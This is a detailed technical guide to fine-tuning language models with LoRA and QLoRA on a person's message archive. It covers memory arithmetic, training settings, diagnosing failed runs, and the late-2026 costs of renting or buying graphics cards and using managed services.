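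Training starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B. BA is then zero, so the model behaves exactly as it did before. If G is the gradient of the loss with respect to W, the chain rule gives gradients of (α/r)GAᵀ for B and (α/r)BᵀG for A. On the first step only B changes, because A's gradient is a multiple of BᵀG and B is still zero.

The factor α/r controls the strength of the correction. BA is a sum of r products, one for each column of B and the matching row of A, so it tends to grow with the rank, and dividing by r offsets that growth. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* says this division makes the best learning rate nearly independent of the rank, so someone who changes the rank can usually keep the same learning rate.

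Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers with seven large matrices each. Their values of p + q are 8,192 for two of the attention matrices, 5,120 for the other two, and 18,432 for each of the three matrices in the feed-forward part, which processes each token separately after attention has brought in information from the others. The total is 81,920 per layer. At rank 8, LoRA trains

81,920 × 8 × 32 = 20,971,520 parameters,

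or 0.26% of the model. At 2 bytes each, they make an adapter file of 42 MB, small enough to send by email if the service allows large attachments. At rank 64, which bigghis used, the file would be 336 MB before counting the vocabulary tables.

The memory for gradients, averages and 32-bit copies shrinks in the same proportion, because only the 21 million trained parameters need them. At 16 bytes per trained parameter, that comes to 0.34 GB. The frozen weights still take 2 bytes each, or 16 GB. Training an 8B model therefore takes slightly more memory than a 16 GB card has, but fits on a 24 GB card with room to spare.

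After training, the owner can add BA to the original weights permanently or load the adapter separately each time. bigghis kept it separate to try several versions without rebuilding the model. Some tools save a complete copy of the merged model after every epoch, and each copy of an 8B model takes 16 GB. taskylizard warns against renting a machine with too little disk space for this, because a full disk can end a run halfway through.

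### QLoRA and the remaining memory

Since LoRA never changes the frozen weights, the software can store them less precisely. QLoRA, which researchers at the University of Washington introduced in 2023, stores each weight in 4 bits, enough to distinguish only 16 values. It takes the weights in blocks of 64, divides each weight by the largest absolute value in its block, and rounds the result to the nearest of 16 fixed levels between −1 and 1. The levels are closer together near zero because most of a model's weights are small.

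Suppose the largest weight in a block is 0.08 and another is 0.030. Dividing the second by the first gives 0.375, and the nearest level is 0.338. The software stores that level's 4-bit number, and when it needs the weight again, it computes 0.338 × 0.08 = 0.027. That is 10% too low, but other weights come out too high, so across billions of weights the errors partly cancel.

Each block's scale, in this case 0.08, must also be stored. A 32-bit scale for every 64 weights would add half a bit per weight, so QLoRA compresses the scales too, which reduces the overhead to about an eighth of a bit. For each calculation, the software expands one layer's weights to 16 bits, uses them and discards the expanded copy. Gradients pass through the frozen weights to A and B, which stay at higher precision.

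In Llama 3.1 8B, this reduces the 7 billion parameters in the layers to 3.6 GB. The two vocabulary tables usually stay at 16 bits and take another 2.1 GB.

| Method for an 8B model | Frozen weights | Trained parameters, gradients and averages | Total before activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | None | 128 GB | 128 GB |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 16.1 GB | 0.3 GB | 16.4 GB |
| QLoRA, rank 8 | 5.7 GB | 0.3 GB | 6.0 GB |

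Activations are the intermediate results a model computes while making its predictions. Training keeps them in memory to compute the gradients. Llama 3.1 8B produces roughly 80,000 activations per token in each layer, or about 5 GB for a 1,024-token example. Gradient checkpointing saves only the input to each layer, which is 4,096 numbers per token, and recomputes the rest one layer at a time. This reduces the 5 GB to 0.27 GB, plus 0.16 GB for the layer being recomputed.

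Checkpointing requires extra computation. A forward pass takes about two operations per parameter for each token. The backward pass takes two more to carry the error signal back through the layers and, in full fine-tuning, another two to compute gradients for the weights. LoRA skips nearly all of the weight-gradient computation, so it needs about four operations instead of six. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret* likewise puts LoRA at 67% of the computation of full fine-tuning. Checkpointing repeats the forward pass, which brings LoRA's total back up to about six.

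An 8-bit optimizer stores each of Adam's two averages in 1 byte instead of 4, which saves 6 bytes per trained parameter. That comes to 48 GB in full fine-tuning of an 8B model, but only 0.13 GB with a rank-8 adapter. bigghis trained about 1.2 billion parameters, so the 8-bit optimizer saved about 7 GB.

The model's output can also take a lot of memory, because the model computes a score for each of the 128,256 entries in its vocabulary for every token. At 32 bits, the scores for 1,024 tokens take 0.5 GB, and their gradients can take another 0.5 GB. Including these and the software's overhead, QLoRA on an 8B model needs about 8 GB, which fits comfortably on a 12 GB card and barely or not at all on an 8 GB card. If memory runs out, shortening the examples is the best fix to try first, because activations and output scores both grow with length.

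### What Unsloth saves

Unsloth is a free package that replaces parts of the standard training software with faster code that uses less memory. Its kernels, the small programs that run on the graphics card, combine steps that would otherwise each write large results to memory. In November 2026, Unsloth's developers compared it with the standard Hugging Face tools for training Inkling 2 Mini. On an A100 with 80 GB, peak memory fell from 58.3 to 29.4 GiB, and the time per training step fell from 16.5 to 9.1 seconds. On a newer workstation card, the RTX PRO 6000, training ran 3.1 times as fast. With settings tuned for a 24 GB card, peak memory was 21.1 GB.

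Most of the memory saving comes from compressing the experts, which the standard tools left at 16 bits. This shrinks the loaded model by 33 GiB, from 47.8 to 14.5, which is more than the whole difference in peak memory. The kernels and other changes save less. Computing the loss without storing the full table of output scores saves 2.3 GB, reusing a smaller workspace for expanding the experts saves 1.1 GB per card, and checkpointing the repeated layers saves about 1 GB. Someone training a dense 8B model, which the standard library compresses properly, can expect a saving closer to these smaller amounts than to the advertised half.

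Unsloth also found that ordinary 4-bit loading could ruin a training run of Inkling 2 Mini without stopping it, because it compresses the small gates that carry information between the model's repeated passes. In Unsloth's tests, the loss then started at 3.4 to 3.9 instead of 0.4 to 1.2. Leaving the gates at 16 bits fixed the problem. A new model may have similar faults, so it is worth chatting with the compressed version before training, since fine-tuning won't repair a model that already writes nonsense.

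Other training tools suit other set-ups. bigghis chose Axolotl, which takes all its settings from one text file and had mature support for training on two graphics cards. taskylizard used torchtune, a library from the makers of PyTorch. The same settings work in all of these tools, under slightly different names.

### A recipe to start from

The settings below follow those that Shi and colleagues chose after trying several, with a few additions.

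| Setting | Starting value | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Matrices with adapters | All seven in each layer | Adapting attention alone works less well |
| Rank | 8 | Enough for tens of thousands of examples |
| Alpha | 16 | Keep it fixed and vary the learning rate |
| Learning rate | 0.0001 | Also try 0.00005 and 0.0002 |
| Batch | 8 single replies, or 1 to 4 whole conversations | Small batches give more adjustments |
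| Epochs | 5 for 500 examples, 4 for 4,000, 3 for 13,000 | Small datasets need more passes |
| Dropout | 0.05 | Slightly discourages memorising |
| Warm-up | First 5–10% of steps | Avoids large early changes |
| Length limit | 1,024 tokens | Saves memory, and most chats are short |

Earlier guides often attached adapters only to the attention matrices. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Primer* advises against this, because attention-only adapters did worse even when a higher rank gave them the same number of trained parameters.

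A rank-8 adapter probably has enough capacity for a personal archive, which is small. Baseten (2025), a company that hosts models, trained adapters of several ranks to write up medical consultations. Ranks 1 and 4 fell behind full fine-tuning at 30,000 examples, while rank 8 and above kept up. Those examples had about 1,000 tokens of output each, or 30 million in total. The largest datasets that Shi and colleagues used contained about 256,000 tokens of replies, less than a hundredth as much. A rank-8 adapter has 82 trained parameters for each of those tokens.

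Raising alpha has partly the same effect as raising the learning rate. Unsloth's sample settings use rank 8, an alpha of 8 and a learning rate of 0.0002. Compared with the recipe above, α/r is 1 instead of 2, but the learning rate is twice as high, so the first changes to the model are about the same size. Varying both at once makes the results hard to interpret.

The batch is the number of examples the software processes before each adjustment. With gradient accumulation, the software can avoid holding them all in memory by processing them one at a time, adding up their gradients and then making a single adjustment. The batch should be smaller when each example is a whole conversation, because one conversation with 15 of Dana's replies contains about 300 tokens for the model to learn from, while eight single replies contain about 160. But replies from one conversation resemble each other,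 so a batch of two to four conversations gives a steadier direction for each adjustment than a single conversation does. *Beware of the Batch Size* (2026) found that larger datasets allow larger batches, which is another reason to keep batches small with a few thousand messages.

Anyone who copies a sample notebook should check how long it trains. Unsloth's notebook stops after 30 steps of four examples each, which is enough to show that the code works but covers only 120 examples.

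### When LoRA matches full fine-tuning

LoRA trains a fraction of a per cent of the model. Thinking Machines argues in *LoRA Without Regret* that it still matches full fine-tuning when the adapter has enough capacity for the dataset and the settings are right, and that most fine-tuning meets these conditions. mlsquare's *Reproducing LoRA without Regret* repeated part of the work with Qwen3-4B and 6,400 examples, about the size of a personal archive, and LoRA again matched full fine-tuning.

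*Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), the largest comparison since then, found a small but consistent gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning's loss on unseen text was equal to or lower than LoRA's in all 72 comparisons, but LoRA achieved a median of 98% of full fine-tuning's improvement. The LoRA adapters trained 3.1–12.6% of the parameters, at least twelve times the share that a rank-8 adapter trains in Llama 3.1 8B, so a smaller adapter might recover less.

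A poorly chosen learning rate can lower the score by more than that. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) trained a model to recognise unsafe prompts, with 15 runs each of full fine-tuning and LoRA. At rates fixed in advance, full fine-tuning scored 84.6% and LoRA 82.6%. When each method used the best rate from a search, full fine-tuning scored 84.1% and LoRA 84.4%. The first choice of rate had lowered LoRA's score by 3.4 points and full fine-tuning's by only 0.2, so the search matters more for LoRA.

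Learning rates from full fine-tuning recipes are far too low for LoRA. The best LoRA rate was about 10 times higher in mlsquare's runs, and chrisg777's summary of *LoRA Without Regret* gives the same figure. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* reports a median of about 33 times, and *LoRA Primer* gives a range of 20 to 100 times. The multiplier varies with the model and the task, so trying three rates is more reliable than calculating one.

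*Learning Rate Matters* (2026) shows how far the learning rate can be from its best value before LoRA's results suffer. A 1B Gemma model trained with LoRA on mathematics problems, in batches of 16, scored 20.0 at a rate of 0.0002 and 19.9 at 0.00036. It scored 9.8 at 0.000011, a typical rate for full fine-tuning, and 1.5 at 0.002. The best rate rose to about 0.0006 for batches of 64 and 0.0011 for batches of 128, so a rate that suits one batch size may not suit another. With each method at its best rate, plain LoRA did about as well as several more elaborate variants. bigghis used one of these, DoRA, but a beginner loses little by leaving it out.

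LoRA may even be better than full fine-tuning for imitating a person. Guo and colleagues got poor results with full fine-tuning, and Shi and colleagues saw more random changes of subject with it. Their archives were small, and a model with 8 billion adjustable parameters has many chances to memorise incidental details when it is trained on a small archive in several passes. The 72 comparisons, by contrast, used a single pass through the data.

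### Signs of a failed run

Training software reports the loss on the training examples and, at intervals, on examples it has held back. Each loss is the average of −ln p per token, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual token. A loss of 3 corresponds to a typical probability of 5%, and a loss of 1 to 37%. In a healthy run, both losses fall quickly at first and then level off. The loss on held-back examples should stay well above zero because nobody's texts are fully predictable.

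Overfitting begins when the held-out loss starts to rise while the training loss keeps falling. In bigghis's run this happened around step 600, which suggested stopping after three epochs. bigghis finished the fourth anyway because the training loss still looked reasonable, as it does during overfitting. An overfitted model repeats whole messages from the archive, gives nearly the same answer to different questions, or mentions a particular pub whenever anyone suggests going out. Saving the adapter after each epoch lets the owner go back to the version with the lowest held-out loss. bigghis held out only 0.5% of the examples. In an archive of 4,000, that would be 20 replies, too few for a dependable curve.

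A very low held-out loss is also a warning sign. Schutera trained a 0.5B Qwen model on Schiller's plays and then on 127 examples of one character, Karl Moor, from *The Robbers*. The final held-out loss was 0.044, which means a typical probability of 96% per token, and no model can predict unseen drama that well. Each example contained three earlier speeches and the next one, so a held-out speech could also appear as context in nearby training examples. There were also only three held-out examples. Despite the low loss, the sample output contains "Frein", which is not a German word, and sentences that change construction partway through. It also continues into another character's speech and then back to Moor, which happens when a model has not learned where its turn ends. Schutera offered the run as proof that the data worked with standard tools and made no claim about the quality of the writing.

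Broken grammar can also come from too high a learning rate, which makes the loss jump upwards or swing widely and the output turn into repeated words or fragments. Restarting at half or a quarter of the rate is usually better than continuing, because the adapter may not recover. If the loss is unusually high from the very first step, a loading or chat format error is more likely than a bad learning rate. Spellings such as "ye" and "soz" show that the model has learned Dana's style, but a model that misspells words Dana always spells correctly has been damaged.

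Neither curve shows whether the model has forgotten other abilities, because both measure only chat messages. A model may get better at imitating Dana with every step while losing the ability to follow instructions, as happened with Lazerowitz's Slack model. Marquardt and Brule checked for this by comparing their models' answers with reference answers for similarity in meaning, and found no decline under any setting. But all their training examples were proper answers to questions, so training kept reinforcing the ability they tested. Training on text messages may not do so, because they often dodge or ignore the question.

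A simple check for lost abilities is to give the model the same dozen requests before and after training, including a sum, a translation and an instruction such as "reply in exactly five words". If it does much worse afterwards, it may help to train for fewer epochs, lower the learning rate or mix some ordinary instruction examples into the training data. Unloading the adapter restores the original model.

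### Free notebooks, Macs and AMD cards

Kaggle, a data science site owned by Google, lets people run code for free on two Nvidia T4 graphics cards with 16 GB of memory each. One T4 is enough for QLoRA on an 8B model. Inkling 2 Mini's 4-bit weights take 14.4 GB, which leaves too little room on one card, so Unsloth's free Kaggle notebook divides the layers between the two, and memory use peaks at about 10 GB on each. Each step of four examples takes 27 seconds, so four epochs over 4,000 single-reply examples would take 30 hours. That makes training on whole conversations or using a smaller model more attractive. Using the notebook also means uploading the messages to Kaggle's servers.

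In one of the smallest home setups, Schutera trained a 0.5B model on an RTX 3060 with 12 GB of memory. The same card could fit an 8B model with QLoRA, but each training step would take much longer.

On Macs with Apple's own chips, the processor and graphics unit share one pool of memory. Apple's free MLX software can train adapters on these Macs, with the frozen weights at 16 bits or in MLX's own 4-bit format. By the arithmetic above, a Mac with 16 GB has room for a 4-bit 8B model if few other programs are open, and one with 32 GB can keep the weights at 16 bits. Macs generally train more slowly than Nvidia cards that hold the same model. Thinking Machines ran Inkling 2 Mini on a MacBook Pro with 48 GB, but running a model takes less memory than training it.

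AMD cards often have more memory than Nvidia cards at the same price. PyTorch, the library underneath most training tools, runs on them through AMD's ROCm software, but AMD officially supports only some of its consumer cards. The 4-bit libraries and fast kernels also usually work on Nvidia cards first. Someone who already owns a supported AMD card can start with 16-bit LoRA on a 3B or 4B model, which doesn't need those libraries or kernels, and move to QLoRA once that works.

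## What a training run costs on rented and owned hardware

The cost of a training run depends on how many calculations it needs, how fast the graphics card performs them and what an hour on that card costs. At rental prices in November 2026, training an 8B model on 13,000 of one person's replies costs $2 to $4. Buying a card just for this is rarely worthwhile, since an RTX 5090, Nvidia's fastest consumer card, costs as much as renting one for about 6,900 hours.

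### Counting the operations

LoRA takes about four operations per base model parameter for each token, or six with gradient checkpointing. Thinking Machines also counts six for each adapter parameter, which adds 0.4% for an 8B model at rank 8.

The number of operations in a run is therefore

C = k × P × D × E,

where k is 4 or 6, P is the number of parameters the model uses per token, D is the number of tokens in the training data and E is the number of epochs. The largest datasets that Shi and colleagues used averaged 8.3 million tokens, and they trained on them for three epochs. For an 8B model without checkpointing, that gives

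C = 4 × (8 × 10⁹) × (8.3 × 10⁶) × 3 = 8.0 × 10¹⁷ operations.

With checkpointing, it is 1.2 × 10¹⁸.

The formula leaves out attention, in which the model compares each token with the earlier ones. In Llama 3.1 8B, attention adds 1–2% to the total for examples of 600 tokens, so it hardly matters for text messages. At 32,000 tokens it would add about 80%.

### From operations to dollars

The RTX 4090 has a peak speed of 165.2 trillion 16-bit operations per second, according to *Rent NVIDIA RTX 4090 GPUs from $0.89/hr*, a page from the graphics card rental company Runpod. The page also lists 330.3 trillion for "sparse" calculations, but a card reaches that speed only when half the model's weights are zero in a regular pattern, which they aren't in ordinary fine-tuning. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre processor, likewise has a usable peak of 989 trillion and an advertised peak of 1,979 trillion.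 An estimate of training time based on the larger figure would be too low by half.

Real runs are slower than the peak because the card spends part of its time moving data. A well-configured run might reach 40% of the peak. Huynh (2026), who works for Beam, which also rents out processors, estimates in *Tinker Model Pricing* that an A100 can process 14 million tokens an hour when training an 8B model with LoRA. At four operations per parameter per token, that is 124 trillion operations per second, or 40% of the A100's peak of 312 trillion. Huynh calls the estimate conservative, but a beginner's run may well be slower, because small batches leave parts of the card idle and with QLoRA the card also has to expand the 4-bit weights. *Profiling LoRA/QLoRA Fine-Tuning Efficiency on Consumer GPUs* (2025) measured how batch size, example length and optimizer affect speed on an RTX 4060. Timing the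 first 50 steps of a run gives a better estimate than a formula.

The table applies the 40% assumption to the 8.0 × 10¹⁷ operations, without checkpointing. The median prices come from Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, which tracks prices from 75 providers and was updated on 6 November 2026. The last column uses rates from Runpod's *GPU Cloud Pricing*, dated later that month.

| Card | Peak (trillion operations per second) | Hours | Cost at median price | Cost at Runpod |
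|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090 | 165 | 3.4 | $1.61 | $2.98 |
| RTX 5090 | 210 | 2.6 | $1.90 | $3.67 |
| L40S | 362 | 1.5 | $2.45 | $1.67 |
| A100 | 312 | 1.8 | $3.44 | $3.88 |
| H100 | 989 | 0.6 | $2.19 | $2.46 |

At median prices, the H100 costs eight times as much per hour as the RTX 4090 but finishes six times as fast, so a run costs only 58 cents more on the H100. Training an 8B model at 16 bits on a 1,024-token example takes about 23 GB before the software's overhead, which is too close to the RTX 4090's 24 GB. Training on that card will therefore usually require checkpointing, which raises the time to 5 hours and the cost to $2.41, eliminating its price advantage. The H100 has 80 GB and doesn't need checkpointing.

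Installing the software and downloading a 16 GB model before training starts might take 20 minutes, which costs 16 cents on an RTX 4090 and $1.31 on an H100. Including that time, the run costs about $2.60 on the RTX 4090 and $3.50 on the H100.

Setup matters even more if the owner trains on whole conversations, which could reduce the 8.3 million tokens to about 600,000. Three epochs on an RTX 4090 would then cost 17 cents and take 22 minutes even with checkpointing, about as long as setup.

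### What people have paid

Published accounts of real runs report similar amounts. Besides the projects by Alex and by Shi and colleagues, *Fine-Tuning an AI* describes how Ian trained a 3B model on sent emails to draft new ones. Two older accounts come from OpenAI customers. *Crafting a Personalized Language Model from Instant Messaging Conversations* (2023) describes a model trained on WhatsApp chats, and Willison's *Fine-tuning GPT3.5-turbo based on 140k slack messages* gives the token count for Lazerowitz's Slack model.

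| Run | Date | Model and data | Hardware or service | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp model | April 2023 | GPT-3 davinci, 10,000 prompts | OpenAI | About $60 |
| Lazerowitz | November 2023 | GPT-3.5 Turbo, 10.4 million tokens | OpenAI | $83.20 |
| Alex, LoRA | June 2024 | Mistral 7B, 15,789 Telegram sessions | One RTX 3090 for 5.5 hours | $2 |
| Alex, full fine-tuning | June 2024 | Mistral 7B, same data | Eight A100s for 20 minutes | $3 |
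| Shi and colleagues | April 2025 | Llama 3.1 8B, personal messages | Together AI | Under $5 |
| Ian | Late 2024 or later | Qwen2.5-3B, sent emails | Cheapest suitable card on Vast.ai | About $1 |

Lazerowitz paid $8 per million tokens. Training an 8B open-weight model now costs about one-eighteenth as much per token at the cheapest managed rate below.

Alex's two runs differed much less in total cost than in hourly price. The full fine-tune used eight A100s at $8.88 an hour, about 25 times the price of the RTX 3090 used for LoRA ($0.362), but it finished in a sixteenth of the time, so it cost about 1.5 times as much. It needed 63 GB of memory on each of the eight cards, compared with 20 GB in total for LoRA. Alex did not find the full fine-tune's results significantly better.

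The LoRA run also gives a rough check on the 40% assumption. At 40% of its peak of 71 trillion operations per second, an RTX 3090 could process about 19 million tokens in 5.5 hours, or about 48 tokens per message over three epochs. Alex's messages were in Russian, which takes more tokens than English, and the sender names added some, but 48 still seems high, so the card was probably running below 40%.

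The $5 that Shi and colleagues report fits their middle-sized datasets of 4,000 examples, which came to 9.6 million tokens over four epochs. At $0.48 per million tokens, the Together AI rate that CostBench's *All Together AI Fine-tuning Plans & Pricing* recorded in May 2026, one such run would cost $4.61. Their largest datasets came to 25 million tokens over three epochs, so a run would cost $12 at the same rate, more than twice the reported figure.

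None of these amounts covers a whole project. Alex's figures exclude "time spent on experiments and bug fixes", and Ian's $1 is the price of each run.

### Rental prices in late 2026

Sarı's median hourly prices for November are $0.48 for the RTX 4090, $0.72 for the RTX 5090, $1.94 for the A100 and $3.92 for the H100. Individual offers vary widely. Listed prices for the H200, which has more memory than the H100, run from $2.09 at Beam to $13.78 at Microsoft Azure.

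Much of the price variation reflects what else the customer gets. Runpod rents the same RTX 4090 for $0.34 an hour on its Community Cloud, which is below the median, and $0.89 on its Secure Cloud, which is nearly twice the median. Outside hosts own the Community Cloud machines, which may be a privacy concern for someone uploading ten years of private messages. A low price also doesn't mean that a card is available. Sarı could confirm availability for 57% of the RTX 4090 listings but only 30% of the H100 listings.

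Whether prices are rising depends on the card and on how one measures. Sarı groups processors by age and gives a median for each group:

| Group | October 2024 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Newest (B200, B300, MI300X, RTX 5090) | $2.12 | $5.45 |
| Middle (including H100, A100 and RTX 4090) | $1.35 | $1.60 |
| Oldest (including V100 and P100) | $1.77 | $1.06 |

Most of the jump in the newest group comes from new products. In October 2024, Nvidia had not yet announced the RTX 5090, and its B200 and B300 were not yet available to rent. The early figure therefore almost certainly describes AMD's MI300X alone, which now has a median price of $2.92, up 38% in two years.

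Using a single provider's prices avoids this problem, and Runpod's have risen steeply. In July 2026, *How Much Does It Cost to Rent a GPU in the Cloud?* (2026), a guide by the marketplace Vast.ai, listed Runpod's rate for the fastest version of the H100 as $2.99 an hour. By late November it was $4.39, 47% more. Over the same months, Runpod's rate for the H200 rose 21% and its rate for the B200 rose 36%.

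Even the H100's increase adds only about 80 cents to a single training run. The increase is a bigger problem for anyone who keeps a processor running all month to serve a model.

Sarı also compared each provider's ordinary price for a processor with its spot price, which is for machines the provider may take back at short notice. The typical spot discount was 46% in both the middle and newest groups. On an RTX 4090, that would save about a dollar on the five-hour run. The training software has to save its progress regularly so that an interruption loses half an hour's work rather than the whole run. Frequent saving is easy because a rank-8 adapter takes up only 42 MB, but the owner still has to notice the interruption and start a new machine. A one-dollar discount is hardly worth that effort unless the owner plans dozens of runs and has a script to restart them.

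### Services that charge by the token

A managed service handles the hardware and the training software. The customer uploads a file of examples, chooses a model and pays for the tokens processed. Tinker, a service from Thinking Machines, requires more programming because the customer writes the training loop, and Tinker runs each step on its own machines.

The table shows what 25 million training tokens would cost at CostBench's rate for Together AI and at the rates in Thinking Machines' *Models & Pricing*. Tokenizers differ, so the same archive would contain somewhat more or fewer tokens with some of these models.

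| Service and model | Price per million tokens | Cost of 25 million |
|---|---|---|
| Together AI, LoRA, models up to 16B | $0.48 | $12 |
| Tinker, Qwen3-8B | $0.44 | $11 |
| Tinker, Qwen3.5-4B | $0.74 | $18 |
| Tinker, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | $1.18 | $29 |
| Tinker, Qwen3.5-9B | $1.46 | $37 |
| Tinker, Qwen3.8-27B | $4.10 | $103 |
| Tinker, Qwen3.8-27B with 256K context | $7.46 | $187 |

Tinker's prices only loosely follow the amount of computation. Qwen3.5-9B costs more than three times as much as the slightly smaller Qwen3-8B, and even the 4B model costs more than the 8B one. For imitating someone's texting style, the older Qwen3-8B is the obvious model to try first. The long-context version of the 27B model costs 82% more than the standard one and has no advantage for short chats.

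Inkling 2 Small, a mixture-of-experts model, costs $1.50 per million tokens to train, about the same as Qwen3.5-9B. It has 594 billion parameters but uses only 17 billion per token. A personal imitation based on it might be better, but the owner could not run it at home, because its weights would take more than 300 GB even at 4 bits. The low training price is a poor reason to choose it. Inkling 2 Mini, which fits on a home machine, is not on Tinker's price list.

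Together AI charges at least $4 per run for most models. At $0.48 per million tokens, that covers 8.3 million tokens, so a run on 500 examples costs as much as one on nearly 4,000. The service shows an estimate before the customer confirms the job, and it refunds jobs that fail because of an error. It does not refund runs that finish normally but produce a bad model, which is a more common problem.

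Turning off packing can multiply the price of a training run on Together AI. Packing, which is normally on, joins short examples together until they fill the length limit. Without it, the company charges for every example as though it were as long as the limit allows. For the same 13,000 examples and three epochs, turning packing off raises the price from $12 to $19 with a limit of 1,024 tokens, or to $153 with a limit of 8,192 tokens.

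A managed service costs several times as much per token as a rented card that could do the same work. Huynh compares Tinker, which charges 44 cents per million tokens for an 8B model, with an A100 rented from Beam at $1.30 an hour, which comes to 9 cents per million tokens. But Tinker charges only for tokens, while a rented card also costs money when it is idle. Huynh says renting becomes cheaper when the card is busy about 40–50% of the time, but Huynh's own figures for an 8B model put the threshold at a little over a fifth of the rented time. At the median price of an A100, the threshold is just under a third.

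The $11 that Tinker charges for the 25 million tokens would rent an RTX 4090 for 23 hours at the median price. Training takes five of those hours. Someone who has never set up a training environment could easily spend the other 18 on mistakes, and would do better to start with a managed service if its privacy terms are acceptable. In July 2026, Huynh reported that new Tinker customers received $150 in free credit, enough for 13 runs of this size.

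### What the customer keeps

OpenAI was once the usual choice for this kind of service, but it is closing its self-serve fine-tuning. Organisations that had never fine-tuned a model have been unable to start since 7 May 2026, according to OpenAI's *Deprecations*. On 2 July, OpenAI also shut out those that had not used a tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can create new jobs until 6 January 2027.

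Existing tuned models work only until OpenAI retires their base model. OpenAI plans to shut down tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo models on 23 October 2026, so a model like the one Lazerowitz paid for in 2023 can last three years at most. Customers cannot move these models elsewhere.

Open-weight models avoid that problem. Stanford RCpedia's *Fine-Tuning Open Source Models* (2025), a guide for the university's researchers, describes how Together AI provides an adapter file that customers can copy to another machine and run there. Tinker also lets customers export their adapters. In June 2026, Tinker stopped offering Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the model Shi and colleagues used. Anyone who had downloaded both the adapter and Meta's weights could keep using them, but to train on newer messages, they would have to train elsewhere or switch to another model. It is best to download the adapter on the day the run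 finishes.

### Why graphics cards became so expensive

Nvidia announced the RTX 5090 in January 2025 at $1,999. By 1 September 2026, the cheapest new one in the United States cost $4,999, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's top-end RTX 5090 gaming GPU now costs at least $5,000*. That price included a power supply and a game, together worth about $200. A year earlier, the cheapest card had cost $2,250. In Germany, the price of one version rose almost as much, from €2,249 to €4,850.

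Tom's Hardware blames demand from AI companies. This demand affects home users partly through memory chips. A B300 has 288 GB of memory, nine times as much as the 32 GB in an RTX 5090. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make most of the world's memory for both kinds of product. The stacked memory in data-centre processors takes more factory capacity per gigabyte than ordinary memory, so switching production lines to it reduces the total number of gigabytes made. New factories take years to build, and in the meantime makers of graphics cards, laptops and phones compete for the remaining memory.

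Graphics card prices kept rising in the autumn. TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026), published on 2 November, found that they had risen 35% in three months. TechSpot checks the cheapest card in stock in each of ten countries, so an unusually expensive model cannot distort its figures. It also mentions reports that the RTX 5090 was in very short supply.

Entry-level cards have also become more expensive. The price of Nvidia's RTX 5050 rose from $310 to $420 in the United States in a single month, leaving it 68% above the recommended price, compared with an average of 41% across the ten countries. The card has only 8 GB of memory, which is barely enough or too little for QLoRA on an 8B model. The same $420 would rent an RTX A5000, an older workstation card with 24 GB, from Runpod for more than 1,500 hours.

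### Renting or buying

At the median rental price of $0.72 an hour, $5,000 pays for 6,944 hours on an RTX 5090, or nine and a half months of continuous use. The 25-million-token run takes 2.6 hours on that card, so the money would pay for about 2,600 runs. Even at Runpod's higher price of $1.39, it would pay for nearly 1,400.

A fuller comparison includes electricity and the card's resale value. Buying becomes cheaper after

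N = (B − S) / (R − e) hours,

where B is the purchase price, S is what the card eventually sells for, R is the hourly rent and e is the hourly cost of electricity. An RTX 5090 draws up to 575 watts. At 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, that is 11.5 cents an hour, so a buyer who never sells the card breaks even after about 8,300 hours. If the card sells for $4,000, the figure drops to about 1,650 hours. If prices return to $2,000, it is nearly 5,000.

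The resale price is very hard to predict. Someone who bought an RTX 5090 for $2,250 in September 2025 could probably have used it for a year and sold it at a profit. A buyer who pays $5,000 now is relying on the shortage to keep the resale price high.

Rents could change too. A host that pays $5,000 for a card and charges $0.72 an hour has to rent it out continuously for most of a year to recover the price, not counting electricity. Current rents may therefore depend on cards that hosts bought when they were cheaper, and could rise as those wear out. But the RTX 5090's rent would have to increase many times over before a person who trains a model twice a year would save money by buying one.

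Someone who already owns a suitable card has little reason to rent one. An RTX 4090 draws about 450 watts, so the five-hour run with checkpointing uses about 2.25 kilowatt-hours of electricity, which costs about 45 cents. The messages also stay on the owner's computer. A buyer who wants the card for games, or for running the finished model every day, can spread its price over those uses too.

People who don't have a suitable GPU and don't want to pay can use Kaggle, which gives each user 30 free GPU-hours a week, according to *I Tried to Clone Myself with AI Using My WhatsApp Data*. Training a small model on whole conversations should fit within one week's allowance.

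### Failed runs, idle machines and the owner's time

*I Tried to Clone Myself with AI Using My WhatsApp Data* describes a project that used most of an expiring $300 Google Cloud credit in 48 hours. The project needed four training runs, at first with Qwen3.5-4B and later with the 9B version. Most of the trouble came from the data and the software.

The chat history included about 5,000 voice messages in Portuguese. The author first transcribed them with a fast program, found that it handled only English, and had to redo them all. The author then spent hours on conflicts between software versions before switching to a ready-made package whose parts were compatible. The first real training run took 13 hours on an L4, a low-cost data-centre card, which would cost about $9 at Runpod's current price.

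After the first training run, the author typed "hi love" to the model, and it replied that the baby was asleep, though he and his wife had no baby. A counting error in the script that put the transcripts back into the chat had attributed hundreds of his wife's messages to him. The learning rate was also too high, and the model had memorised much of its training data. With corrected labels, a lower learning rate, a larger model and a single epoch, the replies became short and believable, though the model still invented plans for the afternoon. Reading a few dozen finished examples before the first run would probably have revealed the wrong labels at no cost.

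The author also paid Google's prices, about $4.40 an hour for an A100, more than twice the median. For a while, the author ran two of these machines at once, one of them for an attempt to train on photos that was later abandoned. But the $300 overstates the cost of training. On the most expensive day, the bill included roughly $75 for rented machines and $160 for Vertex AI, a separate Google service that the author used to make cat videos with the last of the credit.

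Even a project without such mistakes needs several runs. Trying three learning rates on each of two models takes six. Ten runs cost $26 on a rented RTX 4090, at $2.60 each, and $110 on Tinker. Huynh mentions a published tutorial in which training Qwen3-8B on 7,244 examples used about $25 of Tinker credit, including the failed runs.

Running each trial for only a few minutes may save money, but it can lead to the wrong learning rate. Preliminary evidence from Thinking Machines suggests that the best rate for LoRA is about 15 times the full fine-tuning rate in runs of under 100 steps and about 10 times in longer ones. The best rate in a very short trial may therefore be about 50% too high for the real run. Short trials are still useful for finding crashes, missing labels and memory problems.

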